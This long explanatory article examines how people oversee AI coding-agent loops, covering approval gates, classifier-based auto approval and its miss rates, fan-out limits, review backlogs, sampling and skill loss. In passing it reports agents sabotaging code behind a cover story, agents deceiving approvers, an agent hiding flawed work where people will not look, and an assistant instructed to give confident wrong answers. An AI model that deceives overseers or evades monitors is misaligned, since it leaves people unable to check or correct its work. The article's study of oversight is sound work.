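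| How the assistant got permission | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The person set standing rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The model's screening removed eight harmless prompts and still sent all seven unrequested actions for human approval. However, participants were no stricter about the prompts they still received.

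Standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action, after statistical adjustment. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Yan placed some later recruits directly in the standing-rules group, so the assignment was not fully random. Eighteen actions may also be too few to produce the fatigue that Anthropic saw after 50 prompts, in which case a longer test might show more benefit from asking less.

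In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers who had stepped in because an agent was using too much time or money wanted it to check in when its use exceeded expectations, compared with only 20% of the others. Asking at the points where an agent has gone wrong before seems sensible, but the survey didn't measure whether people catch more mistakes there.

### Letting a classifier approve

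Anthropic's answer to the 93% approval rate was to let software make most of the decisions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a model that decides whether to allow or block each action) replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic describes three routes for an action:

1. Actions that only read information go ahead, as do those that the user's narrower permission rules already allow.
2. Edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check, because people can review them later in the version history.
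3. Everything else goes to the classifier. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a blocked action approved. When the classifier refuses an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code asks a person. If nobody is there to ask, the process ends, which in the nightly loop would leave one repair unfinished.

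In Anthropic's first published tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It let through 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Because the 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. MewDesign's receipts avoid this kind of mistake because they state the permitted action and scope, so neither has to be inferred from conversation.

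Ambiguous instructions are therefore a hard test for the classifier. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that left an action's target, extent or risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. The classifier never checks edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. Agents sometimes made such edits instead of running a command to the same effect. Even among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their requests were unlike ordinary use, so the 81% doesn't contradict the 17%.

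Anthropic later ran the classifier on the dangerous commands it had shown to its 1,053 testers, and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). It blocked 800 that people had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have reduced the number of missed commands from 116 to 110. Having 1,053 people review the commands would have added very little protection, at least for commands as obviously dangerous as these.

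Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because people may have used the two modes for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

Auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, though a project's settings file can't switch it on. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

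### Is approval a rubber stamp?

Critics are largely right that approval becomes a rubber stamp when prompts appear dozens of times a day. Defenders of approval gates can reply that this is a poor way to use them. If software handles routine actions and a person sees only a few important decisions, with enough information to judge them, each decision can get proper attention. MewDesign had five test locks in three days, few enough for someone to examine each one. The high rejection rate for plans and the greater caution of developers who read diffs also fit this reply.

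Making approval requests rare is not enough, though. He and colleagues showed each participant only six plans, and most people trusted the faulty ones. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts. How well rare requests work therefore depends heavily on what the approver knows. Making requests rare and also giving the approver good information remains a reasonable design principle, but none of these studies tests that combination, and there is little direct evidence for it.

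In the nightly loop, an informative merge request would show the changed lines, the test results for that exact version, the parts of the product the change affects and a way to undo it. The repository and the test system can supply most of this directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) found that an agent may try to deceive approvers into approving its work, so they need information that does not come from the agent.

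A team can also test its own gate by occasionally adding a harmful change to the morning's pull requests, with the merge disabled. Out of ten such changes, an approver who catches 80% should reject about eight, and one who performs like Anthropic's testers only one or two. If the approver catches that few, the team should not count the gate as protection and should replace it with an enforced limit wherever it can.

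## Supervising several running loops at once

An approval gate pauses an agent before a few chosen actions. Between gates the agent keeps working, and a mistake that triggers no gate, such as misreading a bug report, can spoil everything the agent does afterwards. A person who notices the mistake early can save the rest of the run.

Nobody is awake to supervise the nightly repair loop while it runs. But suppose one of the team's developers also runs loops during the day. One updates the documentation, another translates old code into a newer language, and a third looks for slow database queries. She can supervise these as they run, as long as she doesn't start more than she can follow.

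### Observing, pausing, redirecting and stopping

The supervisor can observe a run, pause it, redirect it with a correction or a new instruction, or stop it. The other three depend on observation because, as Passi and Singh point out, a pause button is no use to someone who can't tell when to press it.

Redirecting an agent is harder when it made the mistake many steps earlier. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, a display that draws a run as a diagram, marks errors in red and lets the user fork the run by starting a new branch from an earlier step. One user forked a run to remind the agent to settle the details of an interface before building it. A fork can't undo anything the first branch did outside its workspace, such as sending an email.

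Agents write much faster than people read, so a developer can't keep up with an agent by reading its full activity log. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of 34 to 47 tokens per second for coding agents, compared with about 5 for an average adult reader. If an agent writes continuously and makes a mistake five minutes into its run, the developer will reach that line after about half an hour, when the agent has been building on the mistake for more than 25 minutes. A developer supervising three agents falls behind three times as fast.

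Even a fast reader could miss the mistake, because a log lists the agent's searches and their results but doesn't mark when the agent accepts a false result as true. It also has no entry for a step the agent skipped, like the averages the fruit-fly agent never computed. Passi and Singh argue that builders tend to display whatever the system can easily produce, when they should start from what a person needs to notice in time to act.

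People delegate work to save effort and attention, as *HANSEL* (2026) points out. Watching an agent live uses up some of both, no matter how good the display is.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers faced a similar problem twenty years ago, when robots became independent enough for one person to control several. They call the number of robots one person can manage the "fan-out". Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person needs to restore its performance.

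Suppose each of the developer's loops can run unattended for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of her attention. When she leaves the first loop, she has 50 minutes before she must return to it, which is enough time for five other loops at 10 minutes each. Together with the first, that makes six. In general,

fan-out = *U* / *A* + 1,

where *U* is the unattended running time and *A* is the attention time.

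If she wants to catch problems sooner and lets each loop run for 20 minutes, she can handle three. Six is also an upper limit, because it keeps her busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Seventy percent of an hour is 42 minutes, enough for four loops.

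The formula applies to robots that are alike and independent. If the loops differ, each one must be able to run unattended for as long as all the others together need attention. One person can't supervise a loop that runs alone for only 20 minutes along with five others that need a total of 50 minutes of attention. Loops are not independent if their agents edit the same files. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

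In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) tested a version of the formula with simulated robots searching a maze. Eight people competed for prizes, each with 18 robots and ten targets to find. They kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots were simple and stopped at the first obstacle. With robots that could plan a path around nearby obstacles, they kept 5.1 moving, and 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles. The number of robots a person can keep moving depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on the robot, so a developer who can handle five loops doing easy repairs may manage only two doing hard ones.

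Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by letting robots run alone until they stopped making progress. This overestimated how long people left them alone in practice. Users stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming, and they often gave a robot short, safe goals because they didn't trust it with longer ones. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to measuring how long a robot stayed active between commands. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) changes the formula to separate how long a robot can run alone from how long the person thinks it can. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could manage.

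### Time lost to waiting and switching

The basic formula also leaves out waiting. While the developer deals with one loop, another may need her, or a loop may have a problem that she hasn't noticed. Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of waiting to the attention time:

fan-out = *U* / (*A* + *W*) + 1,

where *W* is the time a loop waits for her after it first needs attention. The table applies this to loops that run unattended for 50 minutes and need 10 minutes of attention.

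| Waiting time | Calculation | Loops she can handle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 / 10 + 1 | 6 |
| 5 minutes while she finishes with another loop | 50 / 15 + 1 = 4.3 | 4 |
| The same 5 minutes, plus 10 before she notices the problem | 50 / 25 + 1 | 3 |

Getting back into a task takes time too. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling its goal and situation, working out what to do, and giving the command. They expect the first two to take longer as the number of robots grows, so *A* increases with each added loop. Crandall and colleagues note that a robot's performance can keep falling while the operator gets back up to speed, so the operator has to return before the limit is reached. If recalling the task takes four of the developer's ten minutes and a good summary halves that, the number of loops she can run without waiting rises from six to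 seven.

### Problems that go unnoticed

In their own experiment, Cummings and Mitchell found that people lost far more time by failing to notice problems than by dealing with them. Twelve people, most with military and flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. They had two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Three people worked at each of four levels of automated help. At the lowest level, operators had only a table of times and targets. At the highest, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

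Operators took an average of 82 seconds to solve a drone's problem once they had turned to it. A drone waited an average of 35 seconds when it had to queue, but 264 seconds when operators failed to realise that it needed help. The researchers counted the second delay only while the operator was doing nothing else, so being busy with another drone can't explain it.

Including all the waiting reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% at the highest level of help and by up to 67% at lower levels. People did worst with software that warned them of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them, because they became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. With only three people at each level, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between noticing and solving is large.

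These results fit what Bainbridge (1983) called an irony of automation, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies to AI agents. The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is happening, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. Her skills fade over months or years, but she can lose track of the current situation within a single run.

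Mitchell and colleagues connect this to other findings that people who rely on automation become complacent and check it less, tend to accept its suggestions even when they are wrong, and become worse at staying alert for rare events. If 98 of 100 runs go well, nearly every check the developer makes will seem unnecessary. A more reliable agent can therefore be harder to supervise than a less reliable one, although it still causes fewer failures.

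This research applies only partly to agents. A drone that flies into a danger zone may be lost within minutes, whereas a coding agent with a question can usually wait without much harm. If its work is still a draft, the developer can also throw it away. But an agent that has misread its task keeps working, and its work may look as tidy as before. A drone in the wrong place shows up on a map, so the delay in noticing may be longer for agents. Mitchell and colleagues offer an argument without new measurements, so a team would have to measure the delay in its own loops. It could plant a harmless mistake in a few runs and record how long each one goes unnoticed, which would also give it a realistic value for *W*.

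Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice that their coding agent had sabotaged the code. Even when a monitoring system warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code, usually because they had barely reviewed it. Some believed the agent's cover story or had come to trust the agent through routine use. Sabotage is designed to escape notice, so these developers might have caught ordinary mistakes more often.

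### How developers supervise agents now

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight of them usually ran three sessions, and the most anyone had run on their own computer was eight. They started extra sessions mainly to fill the time they would otherwise spend waiting for the first. This could be tiring. One participant, who ran five or six agents at a time, was almost always answering their questions or redirecting them, and compared it to "doing full-time coding again". The fan-out formula predicts this constant activity for someone running as many agents as they can supervise.

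Participants arranged windows side by side, watched for a spinning icon to stop, and kept notes on what they had asked each agent to do. They stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, reported an error or took much longer than expected. Questions and errors needed the quickest response, but participants missed them most often. Some returned to a session to find it had been waiting for an answer. Osmani (2026), in *Own the Outer Loop*, calls the effort of directing many agents an "orchestration tax", because it is easy to start more agents but a person can't pay attention to several at once.

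The largest dataset comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Code, which covers late 2025 and early 2026. The median turn, from when Claude started working until it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. If a person needs another 45 seconds to read the result and reply, the basic formula gives a fan-out of two. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from 25 minutes three months earlier. The data are about a year old, so the median may be out of date.

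Anthropic also compared new and experienced users.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions of experience) | More than 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

The most common reason for interrupting Claude was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.

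### Earned trust or lapsed attention

Anthropic takes these figures as evidence that experienced users monitor their agents actively, letting them work without approving every step and intervening when something goes wrong. Data from the company's own staff offer some support for this view, since people have good reason to intervene less when the agent succeeds more often. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

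The figures can also be read less favourably. The news site The Decoder reported them under the heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", and these users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Other studies suggest that attention fades. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises one in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's work. In another, 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

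A rise in interruptions doesn't show that people catch a larger share of mistakes. New users approve each action, so they can correct the agent by refusing a request, while someone who approves everything automatically has to interrupt the agent to correct it. Anthropic acknowledges that the product's default settings may explain some of the change, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks. Suppose agents go wrong in 6% of a new user's turns and 20% of an experienced user's harder ones, and the users interrupt 5% and 9% of turns respectively. Even if every interruption caught a mistake, the new user would catch 5 out of 6 mistakes and the experienced user only 9 out of 20.

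Data from companies that build their own products on Claude suggest that people supervise agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't. Complex tasks have too many steps for a person to practically approve each one, and experienced users may be more likely to attempt them.

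Both readings can be true of the same person. People come to trust an agent that works well and then check it less closely, as the research on complacency would predict. The field data show that people change how they supervise as they gain experience, but we would have to count the mistakes they miss to know whether they supervise better. The experiments with planted sabotage and dangerous commands come closest to such a count. Most people in both experiments missed the problem, but neither experiment compared new users with experienced ones.

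### Displays with a few decisive signals

If people can't read everything, a display has to select the cues that call for action. In Passi and Singh's walking fly case, the plot of the front legs was one of several such cues.

The agent's task was to label each moment of a video by whether a leg was planted or swinging. Tracking software had already recorded the position of each leg tip in every frame. The agent had to convert these positions into speeds and smooth them, because the raw speeds were so jagged that the labels would have flickered. It could then label a leg as swinging whenever its speed was above a threshold.

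Ryo, the lead researcher, can check whether the agent is plotting the right points by looking at its plot of the alternating legs. A second plot shows the smoothed speed with a dotted line at the threshold, so he can see whether the labels match the movement. Shading marks the periods when the fly is walking, so that he doesn't mistake grooming movements for steps. He doesn't need to follow the agent's code to use these plots, because he already knows how a fly walks.

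Neither plot is likely to reveal labels that are off by one frame. This can happen when an agent passes data between Python, which numbers list items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. A simple program that compares frame numbers before and after the transfer could catch the error more reliably than a person. A display is better suited to mistakes that an expert recognises at a glance but would struggle to define in advance.

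Experiments with displays for agents have so far found larger gains in speed than in judgement. Eight people who used *AgentGUI* (2026) took an average of 90 seconds to answer a question about a recorded run, compared with 145 seconds in an existing interface. The test measured how fast people found information, but not whether they noticed something was wrong.

Long and colleagues tested a display tool during live runs. It helps a developer plan which tasks can run side by side, keeps a summary of each session, and shows each agent as a card that turns yellow and blinks when the agent needs attention. Sixteen developers worked on two small projects for 20 minutes each, one with the tool and one without.

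| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average tasks completed, out of six | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Average of the most agents each person ran at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Participants also reported that keeping track of the agents took less effort, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting them. The experiment tested the planning and the display together, so either could have produced the gains. Participants also didn't have to review or merge code, so the extra tasks completed are not evidence of better supervision.

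A display can make people more confident in wrong answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people run three web tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, but only three participants noticed.

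The researchers then designed a display that listed the requirements of a task and the assumptions the agent had made, and marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Another 12 people used it to judge finished runs, half of which had produced a wrong answer. They took 230 seconds on average to recognise a wrong answer, compared with 271 seconds in the ordinary interface. But they judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, hardly more than the 35 of 48 without the new display. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

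The ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own record, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported it as met. The fly plot, by contrast, shows the measured movement, and Ryo compares it with what he knows about flies. The developer's display could take its signals from the tests, the clock and the changed files instead of the agent's summary.

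| Signal | What it may mean | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has been waiting for five minutes | It has a question | Answer it |
| The same test has failed three times with the same error | The agent is stuck | Redirect it from an earlier step |
| The run has taken three times as long as usual | A command has stopped responding, or the task is too large | Inspect the run, then continue or stop it |
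| The draft changes files unrelated to the task | The agent has misunderstood the task | Pause it and read the changes |

The limits in the table are illustrative, and she would have to adjust them. An alert has to be worth the interruption, and she would learn to ignore alerts if false alarms were frequent. The first three signals show that a run has stopped making progress. Only the last can show that an agent is making steady progress on the wrong task, and only if the mistake leads the agent into unexpected files.

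## Reviewing what the loop produced

A person still has to decide what to do with a run's results, however well the run was supervised. The nightly repair loop leaves 20 proposed changes every morning, and a developer's daytime loops might add five more. Paying for more computing lets the team produce more changes, but doesn't help it read them any faster.

### When changes arrive faster than people can review them

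If the loops propose 25 changes a day and the team can review 20, the backlog grows by five a day. After four working weeks, 100 changes are waiting, and a new one waits five days for review. By then the surrounding code may have changed, so the tests have to run again. Lulla and colleagues found developers describing this problem with nightly loops. Requiring developers to review every change no longer protects a project when there are more changes than they can review.

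Delays grow long even before the team reaches its limit. In the standard queue model, changes arrive at random times, reviews vary randomly in length, and the team deals with one change at a time. If *λ* changes arrive per day and the team can review *μ* per day, the mean time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

1 / (*μ* − *λ*) days, as long as *λ* is smaller than *μ*.

The table uses a capacity of 20 reviews a day.

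| Changes arriving per day | Mean time until reviewed | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 days | 1 |
| 15 | 0.2 days | 3 |
| 18 | 0.5 days | 9 |
| 19 | 1 day | 19 |
| 25 | Keeps rising | Grows by five a day |

Going from 18 to 19 changes a day adds about 6% to the work but doubles the delay, because the team can then clear the backlog from a slow day at a rate of only one change a day instead of two.

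The nightly loop doesn't fit the model exactly, because its 20 changes arrive together. Reviewing them would take the whole day even if every review took the same time, so if the team reviews only 15 on Tuesday, the other five stay in the backlog until the loop produces fewer changes one night.

A designer can prevent this by having the loop count the unreviewed changes before it starts and skip that night's run if there are more than, say, 15. Osmani uses the engineering term "back pressure" for controls that limit how fast a loop runs and how much it may do. Without such a limit, reviewers have to deal with the extra changes, and the easiest way to do that is to read less.

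### A company that doubled its output

That is largely what happened at a mid-sized software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, and records of who used AI tools and how much. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

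AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same over those months. By their main estimate, AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

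The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the rise | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
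| A review by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

Because the volume of pull requests also grew, the number with no human review rose faster than the share in the first row. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase.

The delays followed the same pattern. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged changes took at least 66 hours from the first saved work to the merge. That figure later fell, but mostly because the company put fewer changes through careful review. Among changes that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise.

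He and colleagues found no sign that quality suffered. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging a change labelled as AI-written, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, once the researchers adjusted for how busy the developers were.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence that the missing reviews did no harm. A team undoes a change only after somebody notices a problem, and code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble years later. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than pull requests (2.6-fold compared with 1.8-fold), and the researchers could not tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. The lost reviews may not have caught much, though, since people approved half of all changes without a comment even before the target.

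The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so other firms may see smaller effects. Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. A few prolific contributors may therefore account for much of the gap.

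### Much more code, slightly more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows work into later stages of software development. It uses records from more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matches each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. It then adds up the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

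The combined effect was a 17-fold increase in lines of code changed. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180% and the number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, but releases (packaged versions that users can install) rose by only 30%. The release figure excludes agents that work alone, because they cannot publish a release. Without those agents, commits would have risen by about 140%, still far more than releases.

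Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. If code *C* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and have equal weight (an assumption made here for illustration), the output of one stage is

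(½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code raises it by only 26%, while doubling both doubles it.

The study doesn't separate review from the other human tasks between a commit and a release, such as choosing what to build, testing it and deciding when to publish. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, since a team that publishes every month may put more into each version. The researchers therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

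The two studies measure different things, but together they suggest that a team with more code than it can review may either let the work wait or merge it with less scrutiny. At the company that doubled its output, the number of merged changes reflected the speed-up but did not reflect the reduced scrutiny.

### What a sample can and cannot find

Some companies have stopped human review altogether. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others want a person involved at every step. Sampling is a compromise in which people read some changes and the loop merges the rest if they pass automatic checks. For the nightly loop, this would mean removing the approval gate for the changes nobody reads.

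If a share *p* of changes is faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* changes contains no faulty ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 2% are faulty, a sample of 50 has about a 36% chance of missing them all. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the team has to review 149 changes. Finding no faults in 50 changes is weak reassurance, since the true rate could still plausibly be almost 6%.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fault she sees. If she recognises only half of them, she has about a 61% chance of finding none in a sample of 50, and she needs 299 reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

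The formula also assumes that the sample is a small part of a large total. The nightly loop proposes 100 changes in a working week. If exactly two are faulty, a random sample of 50 will miss both about 25% of the time. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires reviewing 78 changes, so the team might as well review all 100.

Random sampling is better for measuring a fault rate than for removing faults. If 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty, reviewing a random sample of 50 finds one fault on average and leaves 19 in the product. The team can still use sampling to detect that the loop has got worse, especially if the sample covers many nights, because twenty changes from one night may share a cause, such as a misleading note that every agent read.

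A team that mainly wants to prevent harm should sample by risk. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 changes touch payments, logins or stored data, and that 11% of these are faulty, compared with 1% of the other 900. The overall rate is still 2%. The team will see two of the 20 faults on average if it reviews 100 changes at random, but 11 if it reviews the 100 risky ones, and those 11 would probably do the most harm. Where a single mistake would be very harmful or impossible to undo, the team should review every change.

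Risk sampling works only if the team can identify the risky changes before reading them. The files a change touches, its size and the history of that part of the code are reasonable clues. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, developers also use AI reviews to decide where to focus. However, a model that misses a fault will probably also rate the change as safe.

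Some of the sample should remain random. A risk-based sample can't give the overall fault rate, and it will keep missing any kind of fault that nobody thought to list. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent that can predict what people won't inspect could confine its problematic behaviour to that work. A team with time for 20 reviews might check the 15 riskiest changes and five chosen at random from the rest.

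### Comprehension debt

Besides finding faults, review is also meant to keep the team familiar with its own product. When people stop understanding what the loop has produced, comprehension debt builds up, even if every change is correct. Lulla and colleagues connect it to software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey's ideas of cognitive debt, a team's loss of shared understanding of its system, and intent debt, the lack of a record of the goals and reasons behind that system.

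For example, the nightly loop might repair a failed invoice test by rounding each item before adding up the total. The tests pass and a reviewer approves the change without comment. A year later, a new tax rule requires rounding after the items are added, and nobody knows that the code rounds each item or whether some customer depends on it. The team then has to work out what it didn't take the time to understand during review, perhaps in a hurry and with unhappy customers.

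Programmers have always maintained code they didn't write, and they can now ask a model to explain what it does. But if nobody recorded why the code rounds numbers a particular way, the model can only guess at the reason. Having the loop record the reason for each change reduces this problem, though somebody still has to read what it records.

Neither the company study nor the survey of open-source projects measured comprehension directly. The falling share of reviews with comments is consistent with growing debt, but reviewers can understand a change without commenting on it. A team could measure comprehension better by picking a few changes merged last month and asking the people who approved them what the code does and what would break without it.

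### Does delegating weaken the reviewer?

A team can clear its comprehension debt by studying the code, provided its members still have the skill to understand it. Critics of delegation fear that team members will lose that skill or never acquire it.

Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) tested part of this claim in a randomised trial at Anthropic. The trial recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

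Programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance in only about one trial in a hundred. The assistant also didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it.

The gap was largest in debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. The gap was smallest in reading code, arguably the skill closest to reviewing a finished change. The results are therefore more worrying for someone who has to repair a loop's work than for someone who has to read it.

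The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
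| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a few questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The people in the top three rows did about as well as those with no assistant, or better, which suggests that delegation is harmful only when the person stops trying to understand. But as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes, the random assignment supports only the average difference. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able. The groups are also tiny.

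Other experiments differ even in the average effect they found. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had access to AI while studying did better on a later test taken without it. A study session alone raised scores by about one standard deviation, access to AI added roughly a quarter of that, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials by Liu and others with 1,222 participants, in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.4 standard deviations, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who could get cheap AI help with logic puzzles improved less than people who had none, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

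The best explanation for these conflicting results is that the effect depends on whether people use AI to learn or to avoid learning. Several of the trials found a difference between people who used AI for explanations and people who used it for ready answers, but the participants usually chose their own approach. An experiment that randomly assigned people to one approach or the other would be more informative than another comparison of AI with no AI.

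All these trials concern people learning something new over an hour or a few days. An experienced developer who reviews a loop's work for a year might lose a skill she already has. The closest evidence comes from medicine. Studies cited in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) suggest that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopies can become worse at diagnosis without it. It is unclear whether skill at reading code would decline in the same way.

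### How often people accept a wrong answer

A reviewer who has kept her skills may still not use them. Shaw and Nave, at the Wharton School, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chat assistant as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it answer some problems correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a confident explanation.

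In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the assistant and 238 had access to it. Those with access consulted it on just over half the problems. When they consulted it and it gave a wrong answer, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

People with the assistant also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those without it, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

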